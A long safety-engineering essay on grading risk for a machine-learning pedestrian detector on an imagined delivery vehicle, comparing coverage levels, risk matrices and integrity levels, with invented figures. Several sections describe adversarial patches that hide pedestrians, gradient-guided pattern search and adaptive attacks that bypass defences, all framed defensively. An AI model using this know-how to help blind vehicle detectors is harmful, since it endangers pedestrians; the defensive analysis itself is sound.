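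An out-of-distribution detector offers limited protection because an attacker can look for a patch that fools the model while keeping the distance score low. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) notes that detecting adversarial examples is almost as hard as classifying them. Patches that look like natural pictures, such as a dog or a cartoon, are especially difficult. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the patches' data distribution, whereas earlier researchers blamed fine-grained texture.

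With a single list, the assessor can also choose only one label. If someone wears the patch in rain at night, the input is both C3 and C5, and recording only C5 hides the shortage of training data.

### Do attacks leave the data manifold?

Only a tiny share of all possible arrangements of pixels look like photographs. Researchers picture these photograph-like images as a thin, curved surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible images. If attacked images lie off this surface, the training distribution never produces them, which would be a reason to treat them as out-of-distribution.

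Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested this with letters generated from 1,000 fonts, so that they knew the manifold exactly. When they attacked a classifier, the point on the manifold closest to each attacked image was almost always the original image, which means the attacks had left the manifold nearly at right angles. They found a similar result with handwritten characters, although they had to approximate that manifold from nearby examples.

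An attacked image can therefore be outside the training support but very close to the training data. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 colour values per image. If an attacker changes every value by 8/255, a common limit in tests, the attacked image is only about 1.7 units from the original in straight-line distance. Two images with independent colour values and a standard deviation of 0.25 would be about 20 units apart. The density ratio is undefined, as it is for snow, but the distance is small, so an assessor could justify placing the attacked image at either end of a coverage scale.

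Stutz and colleagues also made attacks that stayed on the manifold, for example by removing the tail of a handwritten 8. These were harder to find, and they behaved like ordinary errors. As the number of training images grew from 250 to 40,000, the classifier made fewer mistakes on normal images and resisted these attacks better, but its resistance to the usual, off-manifold attacks hardly changed. If the same holds for the vehicle, collecting images of rain at night would reduce ordinary misses but would not protect against a patch. The experiments used small images and mostly small networks, so they justify caution about the vehicle but not a firm conclusion. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that on-manifold attacks can also be powerful, and that training on attacked images mostly omits them.

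Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, approached the question from the model's side. A feature *f* is useful if it goes together with the correct answer *y* (here +1 or −1) on average, and robustly useful if it still does so after the worst change the attacker can make:

useful: E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ

robustly useful: E[min over δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ

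where ρ and γ are positive. Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature equally.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) describes a test of whether attacks exploit useful but brittle features. The researchers slightly altered CIFAR-10 images until a trained model assigned each to a chosen target class, then relabelled the images with that class. To a person, the new data set looked mislabelled. They trained new models on it and tested them on normal images with correct labels. The new models got 63.3% right when the target classes were random and 43.7% when every class had its own fixed wrong target, compared with 10% for guessing. The attacks had therefore used patterns that help classify ordinary photographs, although people cannot see them.

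This explanation makes it harder to treat C5 as a coverage level, because models can learn these patterns from conditions that the training data cover well. It is also compatible with the work on manifolds, since an altered image can leave the manifold along a pattern that the model learned there. But it does not fit every attack. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use brittle features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular model's weights.

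### What training on attacks achieves

If models failed on attacked inputs mainly because the training data lacked them, adding them should bring the failure rate close to that on ordinary inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled results for 186 models trained on attacked images. The last column compares their accuracy on normal images with that of the same or a similar network without such training.

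| Image set and limit on the attack | Accuracy on normal images | Accuracy under attack | Change in normal accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, each value by 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, each value by 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 |

Although its training data included attacks, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit was wrong on 24.7% of attacked images, almost four times its 6.4% error rate on normal ones. Attacks on the finished model differ from those it trained on, so supporters of C5 could still count them as a shift. But developers cannot close that gap by collecting data, because an attacker can always search for new attacks after training ends.

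The last column matters for the other levels. Only two of the robust models beat their counterpart, both by less than half a point, though about half of the comparisons use a related network instead of an identical one. Suppose training against patches raised the vehicle's C1 miss rate from 0.01% to 0.02%. With 900,000 C1 encounters a year, the company should expect 90 more missed pedestrians, even if no one attacks. In the experiments by Stutz and colleagues, 1.5 to 2 times as much training data made up for the lost accuracy, but Bunzel's results show developers have rarely recovered it on harder images.

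Larger models and more data improve adversarial robustness up to a point. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites research in which accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people.

Results for pedestrian detectors vary more. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 detectors against 94 types of patch. Without a defence, average precision for people was about 31% overall and ranged from 5% to 65% between detectors. The best of the nine defences in their main comparison raised the overall figure to 77%, though its worst case was 56%. Another defence performed almost as well but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving vehicle.

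### Why random tests do not limit an attacker

The upper bound of 0.026% on the vehicle's C1 miss rate holds only if future encounters resemble the tests. An attacker breaks that condition by finding an input that causes a miss and using it repeatedly.

Suppose one printed pattern in a billion hides a person from the detector. If the company tests a million random patterns, it has a 0.1% chance of finding one that does. If it finds none, it can correctly say that fewer than about three in a million random patterns hide a person. But an attacker needs only one, and with access to the model can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the error, then improve a pattern step by step instead of guessing.

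In the notation of Ilyas and colleagues, random tests estimate the average loss, while an attacker aims for the worst loss near each input:

average: E[*L*(*x*, *y*)]

under attack: E[max over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*)]

Because the attacker can always leave the input unchanged, random tests give a lower bound on the failure rate under attack. They do not give an upper bound.

Tests with real attacks raise the minimum but set no maximum, because a better attack may succeed where the tested ones failed. Zheng and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to a defence could largely bypass many existing defences. *Auto-ART* (2026) argues for testing several kinds of change, because a single kind can hide a model's worst failures. Certified defences provide a proven maximum, but only under strict assumptions, such as a limit on the size and number of patches.

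The sum of exposure times failure rate is also harder to estimate for attacks, because attackers may strike more often once they learn that an attack works. The company therefore cannot estimate its exposure separately from its failure rate, as it can for snow, which falls just as often whether or not the detector can handle it.

### Brake fluid and copied attacks

Lohn doubts that certifiers should treat vulnerability to attack like other kinds of brittleness. He points out that a car enthusiast can easily drain a vehicle's brake fluid, yet nobody calls cars brittle for that reason. Society also relies on law and ethics to deter sabotage. He adds that attackers, unlike falling snow, can change their behaviour, and that many defences fail when they do.

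The comparison is fair for a single vehicle but weaker for a fleet. Someone who wants to drain the brake fluid of 500 vehicles has to reach all 500. One poster with an effective pattern could affect every vehicle that drives past, and anyone who has the file can print another. Lohn observes that differences between human operators give some protection against the whole fleet failing at once. Vehicles that run the same model lack that protection. Buying a second model from another supplier may help less than expected, because attacks can transfer between independently trained models. Ilyas and colleagues explain this by arguing that such models often learn the same brittle features.

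An attacker still has to put the pattern where it can do harm, and the law applies to that attacker. The company therefore needs to know how much effort an attack takes, which a coverage grade does not measure.

### Rating attack feasibility beside coverage

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) explains that safety and security engineers assess risk differently because safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers try to stop outsiders from harming the system. She also notes that a threat can count as a type of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a security analysis. The TAID Working Group's guideline similarly lists unrepresentative data, data drift and attacks on inputs as separate risks with partly different remedies. For unrepresentative data, it recommends collecting broader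 data and detecting out-of-distribution inputs. For attacks, it recommends describing the likely attacker and building defences into the algorithm.

Car makers have a standard for the security part, ISO/SAE 21434, whose final draft is ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). The standard replaces likelihood with attack feasibility. Engineers rate the feasibility of each possible route of attack on a four-level scale, from high if it takes little effort, through medium and low, to very low if it takes very high effort (*Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, 2023). They rate effort because attackers choose the easiest route, according to *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry by the software vendor itemis.

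The standard allows three ways of doing this. In the most detailed, engineers score five factors: the time needed, the attacker's expertise, knowledge of the system, the window of opportunity and the equipment. They base the scores on another security standard, ISO/IEC 18045, and add them up, according to documentation from the modelling company No Magic.

The following scores for the delivery vehicle are invented and simpler than the standard's. Each factor gets 0 to 3 points, with more for greater effort. A total of 0 to 4 means high feasibility, 5 to 8 medium, 9 to 12 low and 13 to 15 very low.

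| Factor | Design a new patch | Print a published patch | Alter the camera signal inside the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Expertise | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the system | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Equipment | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| Attack feasibility | Medium | High | Very low |

If someone publishes a working adversarial patch, the feasibility of a patch attack rises from medium to high. Every coverage grade stays the same, because the vehicle, its model and its training data haven't changed.

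The evidence favours keeping these ratings separate from C1 to C4. For a dry street in daylight, the company would record "C1, attack feasibility medium", and for snow "C4, attack feasibility medium" if the same patch could work there. It would also record the miss rate in tests with deliberate attacks separately from the ordinary miss rate. C5 can remain as a flag for inputs that someone may have chosen to cause a failure, as long as nobody reads it as one step beyond C4. The risk matrix can then take coverage and feasibility as separate inputs.

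The five factors in a feasibility rating describe an attacker's means but not motive, so a high rating does not imply that anyone wants to hide a pedestrian from a delivery vehicle. Khlaaf warns that security threat scores in general are subjective, and two engineers could easily disagree by a point or two about expertise. In the table, one more point would move a new patch from medium to low feasibility. The company should record the reason for each score and rate the attack again whenever researchers publish a new patch or the model's weights leak.

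## Combining coverage level and severity in a risk matrix

A system can fail many times in a well-covered condition if it meets that condition often, so coverage is not a likelihood. An assessor can use coverage in a risk matrix in three ways. The assessor can replace likelihood with coverage, so that each cell shows how much evidence the condition needs. The assessor can also derive a failure rate from coverage and multiply it by exposure to get an ordinary likelihood, or add coverage as a third factor beside severity and exposure. Existing standards offer a model for each method, but the coverage versions below are illustrations, and all numbers for the delivery vehicle are invented.

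### Coverage in place of likelihood

The closest precedent is the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012). For software, it replaces the probability of failure with a software control category, which describes how much control the software has over a hazard. The standard places each mishap in the most severe category that lists any result the mishap could produce.

| Severity | Possible results (environmental damage omitted) |
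|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death, permanent total disability, or a loss of at least $10 million |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, injuries or illness that may put three or more people in hospital, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work days, or a loss below $100,000 |

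Autonomous software acts without leaving anyone a chance to intervene safely. Semi-autonomous software leaves time for an operator or an independent safety mechanism to step in. Redundant software has several independent safeguards for each hazard. Influential software only informs an operator, who does not have to act on it to avoid a mishap. Each pairing of control and severity has a criticality index, where 1 is the most demanding.

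| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much work the developers must do. At index 1 they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and carry out in-depth safety tests. At index 2 they can skip the code analysis, and at index 3 the design analysis too. Index 4 requires only safety tests, and index 5 requires nothing. The Department of Defense points out that this table is not an assessment of risk, although it looks like one. If developers leave the required work unfinished, they must record the software's contribution to risk as high for index 1, serious for index 2, medium for index 3 and low for index 4. At index 1,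 the program manager then either pays for the work or prepares a formal case for accepting a high risk.

A matrix based on coverage can follow the same pattern. The next table copies the first four rows of the military table but replaces the control categories with coverage levels. It also reverses the numbering, so that 4 requires the most evidence.

| Coverage | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
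|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| C3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each evidence level includes the requirements of the ones below it.

| Evidence level | What the company must provide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Test results for this condition, separate from the pooled results |
| 2 | Enough tests in this condition to keep the 95% upper bound on the failure rate below a limit set in advance |
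| 3 | Test data that a separate team collected on other days and routes |
| 4 | Evidence that the whole vehicle stays safe when the model fails in this condition |

Level 4 includes factors outside the model because a company usually cannot run enough tests in a rare condition to show that failures are very unlikely.

The military tasks themselves would not suit a learned model. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021) use two package-delivery robots as the example in their US Navy presentation, *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*. They ask what it means to analyse architecture, design or code when even the developer only partly understands how the neural network works. A reviewer could read every line of the delivery vehicle's detector code without learning how the detector behaves in snow.

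The standard may change. A 2023 briefing from NDIA noted that it was under revision and contained no guidance on machine learning. Mutuel (2024), in *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, describes plans to cover machine learning in the next edition, MIL-STD-882F. Her office at the US Army was also adapting its criteria for severity, software control and level of rigor, and she lists training requirements for "safety coverage" among the areas of concern. The existing approach remains in use. In a May 2026 supplement for one of its test centres, the Air Force (2026) applies the software matrix from its *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) but treats serious risks as high.

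Hegna (2019), a retired safety engineer, objects to the military approach as a whole in his memoir, *Software Safety Demonstration and Indemnification*, which he describes as experienced but non-scholarly advocacy. He complains that engineers end up with one measure of risk for hardware and another for software, and cannot compare the two. The evidence matrix has the same weakness. A manager choosing between replacing worn brake pads and testing the detector in snow cannot weigh "0.3 injuries a year" against "evidence level 4". Hegna proposes running random tests, accepting no errors and stating the result as a statistical confidence. That would give a common measure, but snow is too rare for engineers to run enough tests in it.

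### Coverage as a source of failure rates

If the company has measured a failure rate at each coverage level, it can calculate an ordinary likelihood. Besides the yearly number of misses, it needs the share that cause an injury of the given severity, because a risk matrix uses the likelihood of an accident and most misses injure nobody. If one miss in 400 leads to a critical injury, the 80 misses a year in rain at dusk cause 0.2 critical injuries a year, and the 200 in snow cause 0.5.

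The Department of Defense standard describes likelihood levels in words, such as "will occur several times" for an "occasional" mishap across a fleet, and requires programs to document any numbers they use. The risk levels in the following table come from the standard. The yearly bands are invented, except that "improbable" is below one in a million, as it generally is in the standard.

| Likelihood | Accidents a year | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
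|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 to 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 0.1 to 1 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 0.000001 to 0.1 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 0.000001 | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that designers have removed completely.

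Missed pedestrians are a serious risk both in rain at dusk and in snow. The detector also detects people who are not there. Suppose this makes the vehicle brake needlessly 500 times a year in snow, and one stop in 1,000 causes a marginal injury, for example to a cyclist who runs into the back of the vehicle. That is 0.5 injuries a year, which is a medium risk.

The final grade here leaves out the coverage level, which adds nothing to the likelihood once each condition has its own measured miss rate. Coverage helped the company decide where to run separate tests, and it still affects how far anyone can trust the likelihood. Snow had only 30 tests, and the upper bound on its miss rate was 24%. At that rate, the company should expect about 480 misses and 1.2 critical injuries a year, which is a high risk. Rain at dusk had 3,000 tests, and its grade stays at serious even at the upper bound of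 0.26%.

The company can record "serious, possibly high" for snow and "serious" for rain at dusk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a guidance page for military projects, similarly recommends drawing a risk with error bars instead of as a single point, which helps senior managers see the uncertainty.

### Coverage as a third factor

ISO 26262 is a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. Engineers rate severity, exposure and controllability (how easily a driver or someone else can avoid the harm). The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least demanding) to D (most demanding). Combinations below A are labeled "QM", for quality management, and the standard adds no requirements for them beyond ordinary quality control. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for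 AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the full table. The last column is not part of that table.

| Severity | Exposure | Simply controllable | Normally controllable | Difficult or impossible to control | Added here for C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1, light or moderate injuries | Very low | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| | Low | QM | QM | QM | A |
| | Medium | QM | QM | A | B |
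| | High | QM | A | B | C |
| S2, severe injuries, survival probable | Very low | QM | QM | QM | A |
| | Low | QM | QM | A | B |
| | Medium | QM | A | B | C |
| | High | A | B | C | D |
| S3, life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain | Very low | QM | QM | A | B |
| | Low | QM | A | B | C |
| | Medium | A | B | C | D |
| | High | B | C | D | D |

To use coverage as the third factor, the company uses the three controllability columns for coverage levels C1, C2 and C3, and the added column for C4. The resulting grades are not ASILs, because they leave out controllability. A company could keep both coverage and controllability, but it would need a much larger table.

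We can reproduce the original table by numbering the severity classes from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3, then adding the three numbers. A total of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, and the added column continues the pattern. The UK Ministry of Defence shows a matrix from the International Maritime Organization that works the same way, adding a frequency index and a severity index to get the logarithm of the risk. Adding indices approximates multiplying frequencies and harms, provided that each step raises the risk by about the same factor.

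The invented vehicle meets this condition unusually well. Its miss rate rises tenfold from each coverage level to the next, and the company can use tenfold exposure bands: above 10% of encounters is high, 1% to 10% medium, 0.1% to 1% low, and anything less very low. A missed pedestrian in rain at dusk (S2, medium exposure, C2) gets A. A missed pedestrian in snow (S2, low exposure, C4) gets B, and needless braking in snow (S1, low exposure, C4) gets A. A real detector's miss rate could rise unevenly between levels. If it missed pedestrians no more often in snow than in daylight, the table would still rank snow three steps worse.

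The three-factor table can also count exposure twice. Rain at dusk is C2 only because it is eight times as common in operation as in the training data. When it became more common, its exposure class and its coverage level both went up, although the detector handled it no worse than before.

A hazard graded QM can still carry a risk that needs assessment. Abbaspour and colleagues analyse a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the car's perception software misjudges the road, the feature may switch on where the driver still needs to steer. They grade this hazard QM under ISO 26262, partly because the driver remains responsible for the car. But the harm could be severe (S2), and drivers could normally, but not always, avoid it, so ISO 21448, the standard for hazards without a malfunction, still requires an assessment of the remaining risk. In the ISO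 26262 table, this combination of severity and controllability gets QM only when exposure is low or very low. A QM grade for an AI component may therefore reflect only that a condition is rare.

### The same hazards in all three designs

Now suppose the vehicles also meet about ten pedestrians a year in thick smoke from burning buildings. The training data contain no smoke, so the condition is C4. If the detector misses one person in ten in smoke, as it does in snow, the company should expect one miss a year.

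| Hazard | Coverage | Expected failures a year | Evidence level | Risk level from failure rates | Grade with three factors | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, rain at dusk | C2 | 80 | 2 | Serious | A | Medium |
| Missed pedestrian, snow | C4 | 200 | 4 | Serious, possibly high | B | Medium |
| Needless braking, snow | C4 | 500 | 2 | Medium | A | High |
| Missed pedestrian, smoke | C4 | 1 | 4 | Medium | A | Low |

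Attack feasibility has its own column because it is disputed whether adversarial inputs belong on the coverage scale. Feasibility also differs between hazards in the same condition. In snow, an attacker has to design a patch to hide a person, but anyone can make the vehicle brake by holding up a life-size photograph of a person, so the feasibility of that attack is high. In smoke, a printed pattern would be barely visible to the camera.

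In snow, missing a pedestrian and stopping needlessly have the same coverage level but different failure rates. If engineers make the detector report pedestrians more readily, it will miss fewer people but cause more needless stops. Grades based on failure rates could reflect that change, but the evidence matrix and the three-factor table would give the same grades before and after it.

The evidence matrix is the only one of the three that an assessor can use before anyone has estimated exposure or run tests, and it is most useful for planning those tests. Once the company has test results, it should switch to grades based on failure rates, because it would otherwise be using a proxy instead of measurements. The three-factor table is a compromise for conditions where the company knows the exposure but has too few tests to estimate a failure rate.

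### When a rare condition should come first

The evidence matrix puts smoke at level 4 and rain at dusk at level 2. Yet the company expects one miss a year in smoke and 80 in rain at dusk, with the same severity. If it used the evidence levels to decide where to spend money on preventing injuries, it would wrongly favor smoke over rain at dusk.

It might seem cautious to rank smoke first because nobody has measured the miss rate there. But a miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a detector that missed everyone in smoke would produce ten misses a year. Rain at dusk is worse even on a favourable reading of its tests. Three misses in 3,000 tests are compatible with a true rate as low as about 0.027% (a one-sided 95% bound), or 22 misses a year. In general, the expected number of failures in a condition cannot exceed the number of encounters, whatever the failure rate:

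*N*(*c*) · *r*(*c*) ≤ *N*(*c*)

Expected misses in smoke would match those in rain at dusk only if there were at least 80 smoke encounters a year, or 800 if the miss rate in smoke were 10%.

The argument depends on knowing the exposure. If the company got its figure of ten by counting building fires in an average year, one summer of wildfires could make it wrong by a factor of hundreds. The upper limit on misses would rise too, and ranking smoke first would be reasonable until the company had a better estimate. Engineers often know least about exposure to the conditions missing from their data, since both gaps can come from never having operated in those conditions.

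Caution is also justified when the company limits the miss rate in each condition as well as the total. The system may be 100 times as likely to miss a pedestrian in smoke as one in rain at dusk, so a limit for each condition makes smoke urgent no matter how rare it is.

A simple check can correct the evidence matrix for conditions with known exposure. The assessor first grades the hazard as if the model always failed. In smoke, this would mean ten misses and 0.025 critical injuries a year, which is remote and therefore a medium risk. If the company accepts medium risks and smoke also meets any limit set for that condition, the company doesn't need level 4 evidence for smoke. Otherwise, the ranking from the evidence matrix stands. In snow, the same check gives 2,000 misses and five critical injuries a year, so the company still needs the evidence for snow.

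### Criticisms of risk matrices

Risk matrices have problems whatever axes they use. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that neighbouring bands on each axis typically differ by a factor of ten, so two risks in the same cell can differ by a factor of 100. In the military table, an occasional critical mishap could mean a $1 million loss every ten years or a $10 million loss every year. The ministry concludes that a matrix can show large differences in risk but cannot show whether a system meets a numerical target.

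Tony Cox, a risk analyst, raised a more serious objection in 2008. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain his argument with a matrix of two rows and two columns. Risk is frequency times severity, and severe events are rarer according to the formula

frequency = *z* − severity

For example, let *z* be 0.75 and let both axes change from low to high at 0.5. An event with severity 0.7 has a frequency of 0.05 and a risk of 0.035. It counts as a medium risk because its severity is high and its frequency is low. An event with a severity and frequency of 0.375 each has a risk of 0.14, but it counts as a low risk because both ratings are low. Every medium risk on this line is smaller than every low one, so an assessor who used the matrix to rank such a pair would always be wrong, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

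Vatanpour and colleagues checked whether this happens in practice, using 12 infections that people can catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), and risks in the low category differed by a factor of 1,000. But no real infection rated medium had a lower risk than one rated low. The researchers found such reversals only after adding artificial cases from a curve fitted to the data. They conclude that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. The study gives Cox's argument only weak support, though it used one small data set in which almost every real risk was low.

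Coverage grading can have the same problem because poorly covered conditions are often rare. From C1 to C4, the vehicle's encounters fall from 900,000 a year to 2,000 while its miss rate rises from 0.01% to 10%. The two trends nearly cancel, so each level contributes between 80 and 200 misses a year. An assessor who looks only at coverage would rate each level as more dangerous than the one before, even though C2 has slightly fewer misses than C1.

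The grades also depend on how finely the assessor divides the hazards. The UK Ministry of Defence calls one form of this "accident splitting", in which analysts define one safety issue as several accidents, so each appears less risky. If the company divides the rain-at-dusk hazard equally among ten districts, each has 0.02 critical injuries a year, and the risk level falls from serious to medium. But each district also has only 200 training examples, fewer than the minimum of 500, so it moves from C2 to C3 and needs more evidence under the evidence matrix. Two companies with identical vehicles could each choose the division that gives the grade they prefer.

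A related problem is that people using a matrix rate risks one at a time. Missed pedestrians cause between 0.2 and 0.5 critical injuries a year at each of the four coverage levels, so each level is a serious risk. The four levels together account for about 1.4 critical injuries a year, which is a high risk. The company should therefore add a row for missed pedestrians at all levels combined.

The people who grade hazards also introduce errors. The ministry warns that experts who know the matrix may adjust their estimates towards a cell that attracts less scrutiny. A review of 30 petroleum-engineering papers, summarised in the industry magazine JPT, also lists centering bias, the tendency to avoid the highest and lowest categories. Counting training examples makes both biases less likely on the coverage axis, but the company still has to judge severity. For example, a slow vehicle could bruise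 a pedestrian or, much less often, kill one, and an assessor has to decide which outcome to grade.

Readers can misunderstand a matrix even when the grades are right. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments about imaginary flood risks, with a total of 2,699 participants. A matrix did not always work better than a short text. When each category was several times as likely as the one before, people understood the matrix better if the labels showed this (1, 5, 25, 125, 625) than if they ran from 1 to 5. The labels C1 to C4 also misleadingly suggest equal steps, so a company could print the measured miss rates beside them. The participants were members of the public, so the benefit for safety engineers may be smaller, but Sutherland and colleagues cite research in which experts also struggled with logarithmic scales.

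Defenders of risk matrices mostly accept these limits and recommend a narrower use. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner responding directly to Cox, considers matrices very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and for presenting data, but warns that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends using a matrix early in a project to find roughly which issues deserve detailed analysis. This answers the criticism well for most hazards, but less well for rare conditions with high failure rates, which a poor matrix might screen out before the detailed analysis begins.

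### Weighting damage by how likely each scenario is

The detailed analysis can do without categories. Schwerdtner, Greßner and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment for Machine Learning Models*, estimate risk as average damage. Here *f* is the model, *x* an input from its normal environment, δ a disturbance such as rain or sensor noise, and *L* the damage that results from the model's output. The risk is

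ρ = E_x E_δ[*L*(*f*(*x* + δ))]

They estimate it separately for each scenario *i*, by running the model on sample images, and then combine the results with weights α*ᵢ* for how likely each scenario is:

ρ̂ = Σᵢ α*ᵢ* ρ̂*ᵢ*, where Σᵢ α*ᵢ* = 1

They call the separate values ρ̂*ᵢ* key risk indicators. They store the damage for every combination of damage function, image and disturbance in a large table, the risk tensor, so that they don't have to rerun the model whenever an assumption changes. An assessor can then filter the table by scenario and change the weights.

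If every miss counts as one unit of damage, this is the earlier sum of exposure times failure rate and gives the same 550 misses per million encounters.

The damage function adds a way to compare different kinds of accident. Suppose a critical injury costs $2 million and a marginal one $200,000. If one miss in 400 causes a critical injury and one needless stop in 1,000 causes a marginal one, a miss costs $5,000 on average and a needless stop $200.

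| Hazard | Expected damage a year | Risk level from the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian, snow | $1,000,000 | Serious, possibly high |
| Missed pedestrian, rain at dusk | $400,000 | Serious |
| Needless braking, snow | $100,000 | Medium |
| Missed pedestrian, smoke | $5,000 | Medium |

The two medium risks differ by a factor of 20. Even if the detector missed everyone in smoke, the damage would be $50,000 a year, half the damage from needless braking in snow.

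These amounts depend on guesses. If one miss in 100 caused an injury instead of one in 400, every amount for missed pedestrians would be four times as high, and the company might have no data to show which rate is right. Measuring harm in money also equates one permanent disability with ten marginal injuries, which some people will reject. In their own experiment, Schwerdtner and colleagues compared 20 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 under rain, fog, noise and attacks. They measured only how often the predicted class changed and counted every change equally, so they did not test the damage weighting.

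Their treatment of attacks is also doubtful. They suggest, as an example scenario weight, a 0.1% chance that someone has tampered with a street sign. But the frequency of an attack can depend on how well it works, so for the vehicle it is safer to leave attacks out of the sum and keep attack feasibility in its own column.

### Comparison with safety integrity levels

Relative rankings do not show whether any of these failure rates is low enough. Safety integrity levels give a rough benchmark for judging this. Lohn collects their approximate limits from several industries, including those in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics.

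| IEC 61508 level | Failures per hour, continuous use | Failures per use, occasional use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |

Automotive limits run from about 10⁻⁶ failures per hour for ASIL A to 10⁻⁸ for ASIL D. Aviation limits cover a wider range, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹.

The per-use limits are for functions that a system rarely needs, such as an emergency shutdown, so they do not suit a detector whose vehicles meet a million pedestrians a year. Under those limits, the upper bounds on its miss rates would place it at SIL 3 in C1 conditions, SIL 2 in C2 and SIL 1 in C3, and it would fall short of SIL 1 in C4. But if the vehicles drive 100,000 hours in that year, their 550 misses amount to 5.5 × 10⁻³ failures per hour, which is 550 times the hourly limit for SIL 1. In C1 conditions alone, the rate is still about 10⁻³.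 To meet the limit for ASIL D at ten encounters an hour, the detector could miss no more than one person in a billion, and the company would need about three billion tests without a miss to show it.

Lohn reaches a similar conclusion about the best image classifiers of 2020. A system that processed ten images a second would need an accuracy of 99.999997% to meet even the lowest aviation level. That calculation overstates the accuracy needed when a camera sees the same person in many successive images, because the vehicle needs to detect the person only once in time to stop. The vehicle's figures avoid this problem by counting encounters instead of images. Most misses injure nobody, but the ones that do still occur at a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, slightly above the SIL 1 limit.

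The limits apply to whole systems or functions, so engineers can meet them by combining less reliable parts. According to Lohn, car makers can meet ASIL D with two ASIL B components if the two are properly independent. Suppose the vehicle gets a second sensor that also misses 10% of people in snow. If the sensors fail independently, both will miss the same person only 1% of the time. But heavy snow can hide a person from both. If the second sensor misses half of the people that the camera misses, both will miss 5% of people, and adding the sensor will have cut the miss rate by a factor of two instead of ten. The company can find out which figure is more accurate only by testing both sensors together in snow.

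## Acting on the result and revising the grades

Missed pedestrians in snow are a serious and possibly high risk for the delivery company, with 200 expected misses a year. If the company finds that unacceptable, it can respond in several ways, and each changes a different quantity. The results in the table are invented.

| Response | What it changes | Possible result in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Stop operating in snow | Exposure | Encounters fall from 2,000 a year towards zero |
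| Collect snow images and retrain | Conditional failure rate | If the miss rate falls from 10% to 1%, expected misses fall from 200 to 20 |
| Run 300 more tests | Uncertainty | If 10% of tests still fail, the upper bound on the miss rate falls from 24% to about 13% |
| Add a fallback or a second sensor | Harm after the camera model fails | A sensor that detects half of the people the camera misses cuts the misses from 200 to 100 |
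| Drive more slowly | Severity, and the share of misses that injure someone | If one miss in 800 causes a critical injury instead of one in 400, these injuries fall from 0.5 to 0.25 a year |

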